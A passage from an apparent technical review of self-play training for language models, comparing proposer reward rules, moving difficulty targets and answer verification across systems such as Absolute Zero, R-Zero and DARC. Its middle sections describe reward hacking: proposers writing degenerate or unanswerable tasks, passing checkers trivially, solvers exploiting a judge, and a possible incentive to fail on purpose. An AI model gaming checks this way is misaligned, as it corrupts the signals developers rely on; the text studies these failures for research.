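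A system can also reward the variance s(1 − s) itself. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a related rule in SPICE, which writes questions from documents and rewards the proposer when the solver's responses vary by a specific amount. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) applies R-Zero's version to tasks in simulated homes and phone apps, with bonuses for tasks with several parts and for trying different kinds of action.

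### Five tasks under four rules

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each of five tasks. One is a lemma, an intermediate result that would help in many other proofs. Another is a puzzle that strings together many unrelated steps. A third is an unpredictable program, which scrambles a number through hundreds of operations and returns whether the result is even. The program gives the same output every time, so it passes Absolute Zero's check for consistent programs, but the solver can only guess that output.

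| Task | Solved | Zero-sum | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, as min(s, 1 − s) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Contrived many-part puzzle | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| Program with unpredictable output | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Trivial task | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible task | 0 of 8 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

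The zero-sum rule rewards the impossible task most, and the other three rules give it no reward. Zhao and colleagues' rule rewards the puzzle 1.75 times as much as the lemma, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's rule rewards the lemma four times as much as the puzzle.

These rules reward the lemma and the unpredictable program equally, because they use only the solve rate, which is the same for both. *CompassPlay* makes this objection to difficulty rewards in general. Over time, the program may even become the better source of reward. Once the solver has learned the lemma, it succeeds every time and the proposer gets no reward for it. If the solver memorises the program's output for one number, the proposer can choose another, and the solve rate returns to about one half.

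Regret could separate the two tasks if the antagonist were a different model that had already learned the lemma. The antagonist would solve the lemma eight times out of eight and the first solver four times, a difference of 0.5 in their average scores. Both would guess on the program, so their averages would be about equal. Regret would no longer separate the tasks if it used the antagonist's best score, because at least one of eight guesses is almost certain to be right and would be counted as skill.

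R-Zero's scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. R-Zero has no answer key, so it computes s as the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. An impossible question therefore earns the full reward if the solver splits evenly between two wrong answers.

### How the number of attempts changes the target

A system has to estimate s from a few attempts, and this changes which tasks Absolute Zero's rule favours. Suppose a task has a true solve rate s and the solver makes n independent attempts. On average, a share 1 − s of them fail. The rule pays that share, except that it pays 0 instead of 1 when all n fail, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n. Therefore

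expected reward = 1 − s − (1 − s)^n

The slope of this curve is n(1 − s)^(n−1) − 1. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

s = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

For n = 8, the peak is at about 0.26. The last column below gives the chance that all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, which Liu, Belli and colleagues write as s^n + (1 − s)^n. In either case, GRPO gets no learning signal from the group.

| True solve rate | Expected Absolute Zero reward | Chance of no signal for GRPO |
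|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 66% |
| 0.125 | 0.53 | 34% |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 10% |

The formula gives harder tasks a higher reward, provided the solver succeeds at least once. With eight attempts, however, the solver usually fails a very hard task every time, and the proposer gets nothing. A puzzle with a true solve rate of one in eight earns an average of 0.53, hardly more than the lemma's 0.50, because the solver fails all eight attempts about a third of the time.

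The target solve rate also depends on the number of attempts at each task. It is 0.50 with two attempts, 0.17 with 16 and 0.06 with 64, so a developer who uses more computation to measure difficulty more accurately also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks. The variance rule avoids this because sampling n attempts multiplies its expected reward by 1 − 1/n at every solve rate, which leaves the peak at one half.

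R-Zero's use of the most common answer shifts its target slightly. If the solver chooses at random between two answers, the more common one makes up 62 percent of ten attempts on average, not 50. The rule therefore gives the highest reward to questions whose answers are somewhat more scattered than a random choice between two would produce.

### A target that moves as the solver learns

A task's reward depends on its solve rate, so it changes as the solver learns. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalises the proposer's objective as maximising the difficulty of its tasks for the current solver, so each update to the solver changes which tasks the proposer should write.

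*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a change in the solver's ability can lead the proposer to adjust difficulty in the wrong direction. The model puts the solver's ability and the question's difficulty on one scale, and the solve rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). The proposer aims for a solve rate of one half, which occurs when difficulty equals ability. Suppose ability is 0 and difficulty is 0.5. The solve rate is 38 percent, so the proposer's update makes questions easier. Meanwhile, the solver's ability rises to 1, and its solve rate on the original question becomes 62 percent, so the proposer should have made questions harder. The paper proves that a small update always moves difficulty away from the new target when the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability.

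The theorem covers a single update and doesn't show that the loop oscillates. In this model, a proposer that takes smaller steps than the solver falls behind, and its questions become too easy. A proposer that takes larger steps overshoots and then turns back, so difficulty swings from round to round. Neither pattern is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, because difficulty follows the solver's ability, which keeps rising. If the solver forgot old tasks, their solve rates would fall back into the rewarded range, and the reward would again favour proposing them.

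Fan and colleagues looked for instability in a reproduction of R-Zero by testing each round's questions on the solvers from every round, much like a cross-play table for games. The third proposer's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. This is the most direct evidence of oscillation, but the difficulty changed direction only twice, in a single reproduction.

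Fan and colleagues also point out that solvers averaged only 44 percent accuracy on the questions written for their level, with no sign of approaching 50. This is weaker evidence of a missed target, because they measured accuracy using labels from a stronger model, DeepSeek-3.2, while R-Zero rewards agreement among the solver's own answers. When the most common answer is wrong, agreement can be at 50 percent while accuracy is lower.

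Other measurements show difficulty rising more steadily. Huang and colleagues gave one fixed solver 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first three rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 53 to 47 percent. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 48 to 52.5 percent and then fell to 44, but with 200 questions per round, the rise could be chance. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested 800 questions from different points in an Absolute Zero run and found that later ones were generally harder. Absolute Zero updates both roles at every step, so its target moves only slightly between updates. R-Zero trains the proposer for five steps and then the solver for fifteen, so its target stays still and then jumps. This might explain the reversal Fan and colleagues saw in R-Zero.

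DARC avoids the moving target by training the proposer first, against a solver that never changes. The proposer receives a document and a target solve rate τ, which is 0.8 for an easy question, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.2 for a hard one. If a judging model finds that the question is based on the document, the reward is

1 − |s − τ|

and otherwise it is −1. The developers then freeze the proposer, have it write a full set of questions, and train the solver on them from easy to hard. For the answers, a copy of the solver reads the source document and takes a majority vote, while the solver in training sees only the question.

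| Average over nine benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 | 24.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| SPICE | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| DARC | 52.2 | 56.3 | 40.6 |

SPICE is the closest comparison, because Fan and colleagues ran it with the same documents and its proposer's reward still depends on the current solver. DARC's lead of about two points could come from its fixed target, its better answers or its easy-to-hard order. When Fan and colleagues removed parts of DARC one at a time, the 4B model's mathematics average fell by 1.7 points with majority-vote labels made without the documents, by 1.4 with only easy questions, and by 1.2 with an untrained proposer. They did not test DARC with a proposer whose reward depends on the current solver, so the experiments don't isolate the benefit of a fixed target.

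The results suggest that a proposer does not need to follow one solver closely. Questions written by the 4B proposer raised the 8B model's mathematics average from 63.3 to 70.9, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with its own proposer. But the hard questions in a fixed set are hard for the original model, and once the solver can answer them, the loop produces no harder ones.

### One model in both roles

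Using one model as both proposer and solver, as Absolute Zero and *Language Self-Play* do, takes less memory than using two, and *Language Self-Play* argues that training against a separate adversary is unstable. But because the two roles share weights, training the model to write tasks also changes how it solves them.

Huang and colleagues tested this by running R-Zero with one shared model. The scores below are average percentages on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, which started at about 42.6. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose majority answer was correct.

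| Solver training steps | Two models: score | Two models: label accuracy | One model: score | One model: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0 | 47.3 | 63.4 |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.6 | 32.6 |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 33.8 |

The shared model peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. If so, the damage depends on labelling by majority vote. In Absolute Zero, Python determines the answer, so a mistake shared by both roles can't make a wrong answer count as right. The result is a good reason to separate the roles when the solver supplies its own labels, but it isn't evidence that sharing a model harms every system.

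Whether the proposer and solver can gain by cooperating depends on the reward rule. Suppose a model is trained on the sum of the two roles' average rewards. Under the zero-sum rule, the sum is always 1, so cooperation gains nothing. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the sum is 1 for every task that the model solves at least once and 0 for the rest, so the roles share an interest only in avoiding impossible tasks. Under R-Zero's rule, the sum is 1 for a task that the model always solves but 1.5 for one that it solves half the time, so the model would benefit from deliberately failing half its attempts at an easy task.

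The systems with shared weights don't train the model this way. Absolute Zero's stated objective adds the two rewards, but its updates credit each piece of text only with the reward for the role that produced it. *Language Self-Play* does the same. The solver's failed attempts become less likely even if they increased the proposer's reward, so neither system gives the solver a direct incentive to fail on purpose.

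Because updates for one role also change the other, the proposer could still drift indirectly towards a narrow range of tasks that the shared model can easily write and solves about as often as the reward requires. Chae and colleagues found one sign of interaction between the roles in a three-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell faster when both roles were trained than when only the solver was. They suggest that updating both roles doubles the pressure on the same weights. This loss of variety could happen without any coordination between the roles. A more direct test would give the proposer's tasks to a separate model of similar ability. If that model solved many tasks that the shared model kept failing, the shared model's solve rate would not reflect real difficulty.

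### Comparisons of proposer rewards

Chae and colleagues compared two of the rules directly by training Absolute Zero on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, once with its usual reward and once with R-Zero's, which peaks at one half. The change had little effect on entropy, and final validation accuracy was 2 percent lower. They conclude that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of that system.

Sampling makes the small difference less surprising. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's usual reward favours a solve rate of about 0.26, so the experiment compared targets of 0.26 and 0.5 rather than near-impossible and moderate tasks. It covered only one model, and a 2 percent gap could easily arise by chance. The result suggests that the exact target matters little between 0.26 and 0.5, but it doesn't establish which rule is better.

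The choice of reward formula can't matter much where training the proposer adds little. *CompassPlay* compares training the proposer on Absolute Zero's reward with training only the solver, again on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. *R-Zero* makes a similar comparison by training a solver on questions from an untrained proposer.

| System and benchmarks | Before training | Proposer reward unused | Proposer trained |
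|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, programming | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Absolute Zero, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| R-Zero with Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero with Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

Chae and colleagues found that training the proposer in Absolute Zero added 1.9 points in programming and nothing in mathematics, although the solver-only figures come from a single run. This result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' own comparison. Chae and colleagues still call the proposer the critical component, because it supplies varied and increasingly difficult questions. The proposer can be critical even if training it adds little, since a model can write useful tasks from its prompt without being rewarded for them. The proposer's reward made more difference in R-Zero, especially for the 4B model, so Chae and colleagues' comparison may not apply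 there.

Two other comparisons changed more than the formula for difficulty. In *Language Self-Play*, adding the quality score to the zero-sum rule raised the win rate against the starting model only from 40.1 to 40.6 percent. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a much larger gap on optimisation problems, where a reward based on a problem's structure beat one based on solve rate on all six benchmarks, by 58.6 to 29.7 percent on the benchmark where they differed most. But the structural reward guided the proposer throughout training, while the solve-rate version learned from a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance, so the training method may explain more of the gap than the reward does.

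*CompassPlay* changed only the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero's training. The new reward is based on the solver's gradients, which can distinguish tasks with the same solve rate. Training with it led to scores 1.5 points higher in programming and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than training with Absolute Zero's reward.

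## Degenerate tasks that proposers learn to write

When a proposer's reward is based on solve rate, a task that confuses the solver earns as much as one that teaches it something. With enough training, some proposers learn to write confusing tasks. A task is degenerate if it earns the proposer a reward but gives the solver little practice in the skills the designers wanted it to learn. The best-documented examples come from theorem proving, where a program checks every proof, so a wrong answer key can't explain these examples.

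### A proposer, a solver and a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, aimed to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. The theorems are written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and come mostly from school, competition and undergraduate mathematics. Before training, the team removed easy theorems and tried to remove false ones.

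Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs. Separate copies act as the solver, the proposer (which they call the Conjecturer) and a Guide that rates the proposer's theorems. The Guide's weights stay fixed during self-play. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
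2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide rates each new theorem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its statement.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved at most half the time, and the proposer trains on its reward.

The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt failed or the theorem was among the easiest 30 percent in the batch. The Guide's score is

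relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, and complexity runs from 0 to 4 and measures how convoluted the theorem's conclusion is. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The score can't fall below zero, and it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The table applies these rules to four invented theorems, none of which is among the easiest 30 percent or has redundant assumptions.

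| New theorem | Solved | Difficulty score | Guide's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and directly useful | 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Useful, with a moderately complex conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Useful topic, with a very tangled conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear but unrelated to the target | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a theorem that the Guide rates zero scores zero overall, however difficult it is. Difficulty can still make up for a mediocre rating, which is why the second theorem scores higher than the first.

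Over more than 200 rounds, the system proved more targets than the best of three methods that trained on the targets alone. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually prove, and the estimate was 7 percent higher with self-play. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could with four attempts at each.

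The best method without self-play left 1,346 targets unproved after four million attempts, and the self-play system proved almost 10 percent of these in eight million attempts. This comparison somewhat favors self-play, because it had twice as many attempts and because a second run of the other method would probably also have proved a few targets that the first missed.

### Conclusions joined by "or"

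Bailey and colleagues then trained a version without the Guide, in which the proposer earned only the difficulty score. After about four million attempts, this proposer began to produce far more theorems suitable for training, but they did not help the solver prove more targets. The share of theorems with conclusions joined by "or" rose above 80 percent, compared with less than 10 percent among the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels.

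A proposer may settle on "or" because adding clauses with it can make a provable theorem harder but never unprovable. A statement of the form "A or B" is true if either part is true, but to prove it, the solver usually has to choose a part that it can prove. Suppose it can prove A half the time, and the proposer adds three false clauses. If the solver chooses among the four parts at random, its solve rate falls from one half to one eighth and the difficulty score rises from 0.5 to 0.875, even though the new clauses add no useful mathematics.

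After 195 rounds, for example, the proposer with the Guide wrote a version of one target that assumed an order for some side lengths, which is one of the cases a proof of the target has to consider. For the same target, the proposer without the Guide wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

### Removing other parts of the system

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
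| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Proposer frozen, no Guide | Worse than a trained proposer without the Guide, but better than no self-play |
| Proposer not shown the targets, no Guide | No better than no self-play |
| Full system with a different training rule for the solver (CISPO) | About the same ceiling as that rule without self-play |

The fourth version asked the proposer for a theorem from any area of mathematics and again rewarded it only by the difficulty score. The proposer wrote plenty of theorems that the solver found hard, but practising them did not help the solver with the targets. The version in the second row differed only in showing the proposer an unsolved target, so its whole gain over training without self-play depended on showing that target.

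Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning to write degenerate theorems. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, also used a fixed model to generate problems. In the experiment with the frozen proposer, the solver soon mastered what the proposer could write, and the number of useful training theorems fell. The frozen version still did worse than the version whose proposer was trained on a flawed reward and drifted into "or" statements.

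In the last version, the solver was trained with CISPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does. CISPO quickly made the solver almost deterministic, so its eight attempts at a theorem tended to all succeed or all fail, which left the proposer with no reward to learn from. The main system's training rule kept the solver's attempts varied. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO might also work with a KL penalty or a bonus for variety.

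They also looked for signs that the new theorems served as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets that the system proved, the solver trained on more of the related theorems as it came closer to a proof. This would happen if the related theorems helped, but also if the solver was improving in that area for other reasons and could prove more of them.

### How much the degenerate theorems cost

The gap between the ceilings with and without the Guide is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 theorems. This is only slightly above the 1.1 percent below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution, because the fitted ceiling varied by about that much when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Leaving out the last 30 percent of the main run lowered its ceiling by 1.6 percent, as much as removing the Guide did. These checks reuse data from one run, so they do not show how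 much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated.

The system with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is some evidence that the benefit is real. The proposer without the Guide changed sharply at four million attempts, but the system with the Guide was already ahead by then, so preventing that change cannot explain the whole lead. The Guide may also have helped by favouring more relevant theorems from the start.

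*CompassPlay* also compares rewards on the same 3,323 targets, using a proposer that starts from theorems the solver has already proved. After 150 rounds, with one run per reward, a reward based on difficulty alone had led to 2,010 proofs, and the paper's own reward had led to 2,031. Both experiments suggest that a proposer trained only on difficulty can still support most of the progress.

The harm could grow in a longer run, because a solver can learn little from a proposer that writes almost nothing but degenerate theorems. Bailey and colleagues argue that this is why self-play methods plateau. They fitted curves to try to predict such a plateau, and the curves show only a small difference.

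### When questions have no right answer

The harm can be greater when no proof checker guarantees that a task makes sense. R-Zero rewards questions that the solver answers inconsistently, so a question with a missing condition or contradictory assumptions can earn the full reward. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth.

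One experiment measured how invalid questions affect the solver by training two copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on a different set of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and replaced with repaired versions in the other.

| Model | Average over seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2% |
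| Trained with the invalid questions | 46.5% |
| Trained with the repaired questions | 49.9% |

The invalid questions eliminated almost all the gain from training. However, GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the repairs, so part of the difference could come from a much stronger model improving 40 percent of the questions. Li and colleagues asked it to keep each question's subject and change the difficulty as little as possible, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

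### Getting past the checker

A proposer can also pass a check without achieving its purpose. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Absolute Zero's programs steadily harder by building new ones from old ones. Half the time, they asked the proposer for a program f that used one to three earlier programs, and they rejected any f that didn't use all of them. Given an earlier program g, the proposer often wrote an f that just returned g(x), which passed the check but made the task no harder.

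The proposer may not have learned this from its reward, since returning g(x) is also the easiest way to follow the instruction. Zhao and colleagues give no figures on whether it became more common during training. They saw no significant benefit from composite programs and dropped the idea. They suggest running both programs and penalising f when its output equals g's, but did not try this. A proposer could get around that check, for example by returning g(x) + 1.

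Some of Absolute Zero's programs also contained global variables that revealed the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed these variables, performance on the system's own tasks fell, so they kept the variables. They suggest that a solver can still learn from reasoning towards an answer it has seen. But removing the answers makes the tasks harder, which would lower the scores whether or not the leaks helped the solver learn.

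The checker is easier to exploit when the proposer writes part of it. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and solve logic puzzles. For each tool-calling task, the proposer writes a prompt and a hidden reference answer, and the checker compares the solver's response with that answer. The proposer's basic reward is the same as R-Zero's and peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Huang, Cheng and colleagues warn that a proposer trained only on this reward tends to create false difficulty by writing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks.

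Suppose a prompt asks for a restaurant booking on Saturday evening without giving a time, and the hidden answer is 7 pm. If the solver guesses 7 pm half the time, the proposer earns nearly the full reward for a question that has no right answer. Even an impossible task could earn the proposer something, because the solver gets 0.1 for a correctly formatted tool call, and an average solver score of 0.1 would earn the proposer 0.2 under the reward formula.

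Skill Self-Play therefore gives no difficulty reward to a task that fails its validity checks. The task must have the right format, and the solver's most common answer in ten attempts must match the hidden one. In the booking example, a task with a hidden answer of 8 pm would fail if the solver answered 7 pm in six of the ten attempts. The same task with a hidden answer of 7 pm would pass, although the question is just as ambiguous. The check also rejects valid tasks that the solver usually gets wrong in the same way, and these may be the most useful for training it.

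A library of "skills" provides further protection. Each skill contains instructions, examples and checks for one type of task, and the system adds, revises and removes skills during training. For restaurant bookings, the skill's instructions to the proposer require the user to state the date, time and number of guests, and its checks require the restaurant's identifier to come from an earlier message. Half of the tool-calling tasks come from skills and half from a proposer working without them, because training on skill-based tasks alone gave worse results.

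| Training method, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average score on tool calling |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2% |
| Self-play without skills | 64.1% |
| Skills that never change | 64.4% |
| Evolving skills, frozen proposer | 64.6% |
| Full system | 66.7% |

The largest difference came from a weaker starting model, Ministral-3-8B, which stayed at about 21 percent with ordinary self-play but reached 63.6 percent with skills. Huang, Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's inability to write valid tasks unaided. For logic puzzles, they could not run ordinary self-play because the proposer failed to produce valid puzzles.

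These results support giving the proposer more guidance, but they don't show how much the validity checks helped, because the version without skills also filtered its tasks and no comparison removed only the checks. The tasks from ordinary self-play did not become artificially hard. Those that passed the filter covered a narrow range of topics and had an average solve rate of about 70 percent, compared with about 57 percent for tasks written with skills.

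### Pleasing a judge

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* covers open-ended requests, whose answers no program can check, so a reward model scores the solver's responses. In some experiments, the contest between proposer and solver eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

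In the Python case, the solver exploited the judge, so the proposer's requests may have been sensible. The reward model was a poor guide in general, since higher scores from it did not lead to better results on AlpacaEval with any training method the researchers used. They switched to Skywork-Reward-V2 for the published results.

Their added quality score comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, which answers seven yes-or-no questions about each request and response. Two concern the request: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the wording is clear, specific and well structured. The other five concern the response, including whether it is useful and whether the user would like its style. Each yes adds a point to the solver's reward, and the proposer receives the average over the solver's responses:

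proposer's reward = average quality score − average reward-model score

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ties are possible, and the original model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself.

| Starting point | Before self-play | Without the quality score | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
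| Model already trained on the Alpaca dataset of requests | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The quality score mattered more for the model with earlier training. Self-play raised that model's win rate by 2.2 points when the score was used and lowered it slightly when it wasn't. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and even the larger improvement could be partly due to chance.

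The previously trained model also improved on some kinds of request and got worse on others, which the overall figures don't show. Its win rate rose from 28.7 to 46.3 percent on Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational questions within AlpacaEval, but fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. The researchers think this is because their method favours structured, orderly requests. A score intended to keep out nonsense may therefore have shifted the curriculum towards requests of that kind.

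They report that with the quality score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". But none of the seven questions asks whether a request is possible. One published example, from iteration 1,500, asks for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with a working compiler, in under 1,000 characters. It could easily pass both questions about the request. The formula also encourages the proposer to write requests on which the two judges disagree, since its reward is highest when the quality score is high and the reward model's score is low.

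### Can a guiding model be gamed?

| System | What the model produced | What it exploited | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guided Self-Play without the Guide | Long theorems joined by "or" | Difficulty measure | Measured throughout training |
| R-Zero | Questions with no right answer | Difficulty measure | Measured on 200 questions per round |
| Absolute Zero | Programs that return g(x) | Checker | Described without figures |
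| Skill Self-Play | Ill-posed or unsolvable tasks | Checker | Described as a risk, without figures |
| Language Self-Play | Python answers to most requests | Judge | Described without figures |

Developers can often repair a checker by adding another exact test, though they may have to do so repeatedly. No exact test would catch the theorems joined by "or", because they are valid and the solver finds them hard. Recognising that they are not worth proving takes judgement, which is why Bailey and colleagues added a Guide. But training then rewards the proposer for high scores from the Guide, so the proposer could learn to exploit the Guide's mistakes too.

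An opponent trained against a frozen copy of KataGo found such mistakes, and the Guide is also a frozen model. The analogy is limited because that opponent was rewarded only for winning, while the proposer must also write theorems that the solver sometimes proves. In the main run, the Guide's average score started high and stayed there. This could happen if the theorems remained good, but also if the proposer had learned to write bad theorems that the Guide scored highly.

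The stable length of the conclusions and the low share of "or" statements don't rule out gaming either. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they looked for flawed theorems and told the Guide to mark them down. The final instructions explicitly mention "or" clauses, so the measurements show that the Guide blocked the main loophole after people had already found it. The solver's results on the targets are better evidence. It kept proving new ones, and Lean checked the proofs independently of the Guide, so any gaming was not severe enough to stop progress.

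The scoring formula can be gamed in at least one way. In the invented example above, a hard theorem unrelated to the target earned 3.5, the same as a directly useful one of moderate difficulty, because a clear statement earns three points by itself. The high average score suggests that the proposer did not drift far toward such theorems. Researchers could test for gaming more directly by having a different model, or mathematicians, rate theorems from early and late in training. If these ratings fell while the Guide's stayed high, the proposer would have learned to write theorems that the Guide overrates.

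Other rewards meant to improve on solve rate have also needed safeguards against exploitation. CompassPlay's reward for tasks that resemble useful training led its theorem proposer to copy the theorems in its prompt. *G-Zero* (2026) rewards a proposer for writing hints that change another model's answers. Its developers expected the proposer to pad the hints to cause such changes, so they subtract 0.03 from the reward for every 100 characters beyond the first 200 and also penalise repetition.

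Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to fall short on the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the solver improves. They propose training the Guide on the solver's progress, for example by rating theorems highly if a proof of the target soon followed. This would tie the ratings to results that Lean can check, but they have not tested the idea.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained the judge during self-play. They argue that once a solver has learned every distinction a fixed judge can make, it can learn nothing more from that judge's scores. Their judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. It learns to prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's, and an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task to one written in a single attempt. The ranking doesn't use the judge's own scores, so training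 doesn't simply reinforce the judge's existing preferences.

The system improved for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two. It also did better than a version with a frozen judge. But training the judge could teach it to favour length, because answers assembled from several parts are probably longer. The solver could then raise its score by writing longer answers.

Li and colleagues instead used labels from GPT-5.6-Sol to teach the solver to recognise invalid questions before self-play began. During self-play, the proposer loses reward if the solver judges a question invalid in more than half of its responses. A small share of the original labelled examples stays in the training data so that the solver does not lose this ability. After ten rounds, the system scored 5.8 points above the starting model in mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. Part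 of that difference comes from a second check, which penalises repeated questions.

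## Checking answers and admitting tasks to training

A proposer–solver loop needs a data gate to select which tasks enter training and a verifier to determine which answers earn a reward. Errors can get in through either, and experiments have given conflicting results on which does more to keep training stable.

### Sources of correctness

A verifier is sound if every answer it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct answer. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms to compare ways of checking programs. Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs, are unsound. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test is whether the program returns "true" for 3, a program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else would pass.

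Running a program checks answers more reliably when the task is to predict the program's output, as in Absolute Zero, because the run produces the correct answer. This works only if the program gives the same output every time.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Verus are sound, barring bugs in the checker. Verus checks a Rust program against a specification, a mathematical statement of the inputs the program must accept and the outputs it must produce. A program that passes meets its specification on every permitted input. But no such tool can also be complete, meaning able to verify every correct program, for a general-purpose language, so Verus rejects some correct programs that come without enough proof steps. The specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

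| Source of correctness | Can it accept a wrong answer? | Can it reject a right one? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program to get its output | Only if the output varies | Only if the output varies |
| Unit tests | Yes, if the error lies outside the tested inputs | Only if a test is wrong |
| Proof checker | No, relative to the specification | Yes, if proof steps are missing |
| Majority vote | Yes, if the commonest answer is wrong | Yes, in the same case |
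| Judging model | Yes | Yes |

Judging models can assess answers that no program can check, but Chen and colleagues point out that the judge's competence limits the value of its rewards. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The judges averaged 36 to 54 percent accuracy, about what guessing would give. A rubric, or written list of criteria, raised their accuracy to between 64 and 84 percent. Judges should make fewer errors on ordinary answers, but training rewards a solver for finding whatever misleads its judge.

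### R-Zero's majority vote

Each round of R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues designed to work without an answer key, has five steps:

1. The proposer trains for five steps against a frozen solver, with a reward that peaks when half the solver's answers agree.
2. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 questions.
3. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
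4. The gate keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
5. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The gate removes easy questions and questions whose answers vary so much that the question may be ambiguous. Without it, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 percent in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 percent in general reasoning.

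But the gate can't detect a mistake that the solver makes often. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer to a question 60 percent of the time and the right answer otherwise. With ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins the vote 73 percent of the time, and 69 percent of the time among cases that pass the gate. When it wins, training rewards the mistake and penalises the correct answer.

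Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy for the four-billion-parameter model twice, using a different stronger model each time to supply the reference answers.

| Round | Label accuracy, GPT-4o as reference | Label accuracy, Gemini as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
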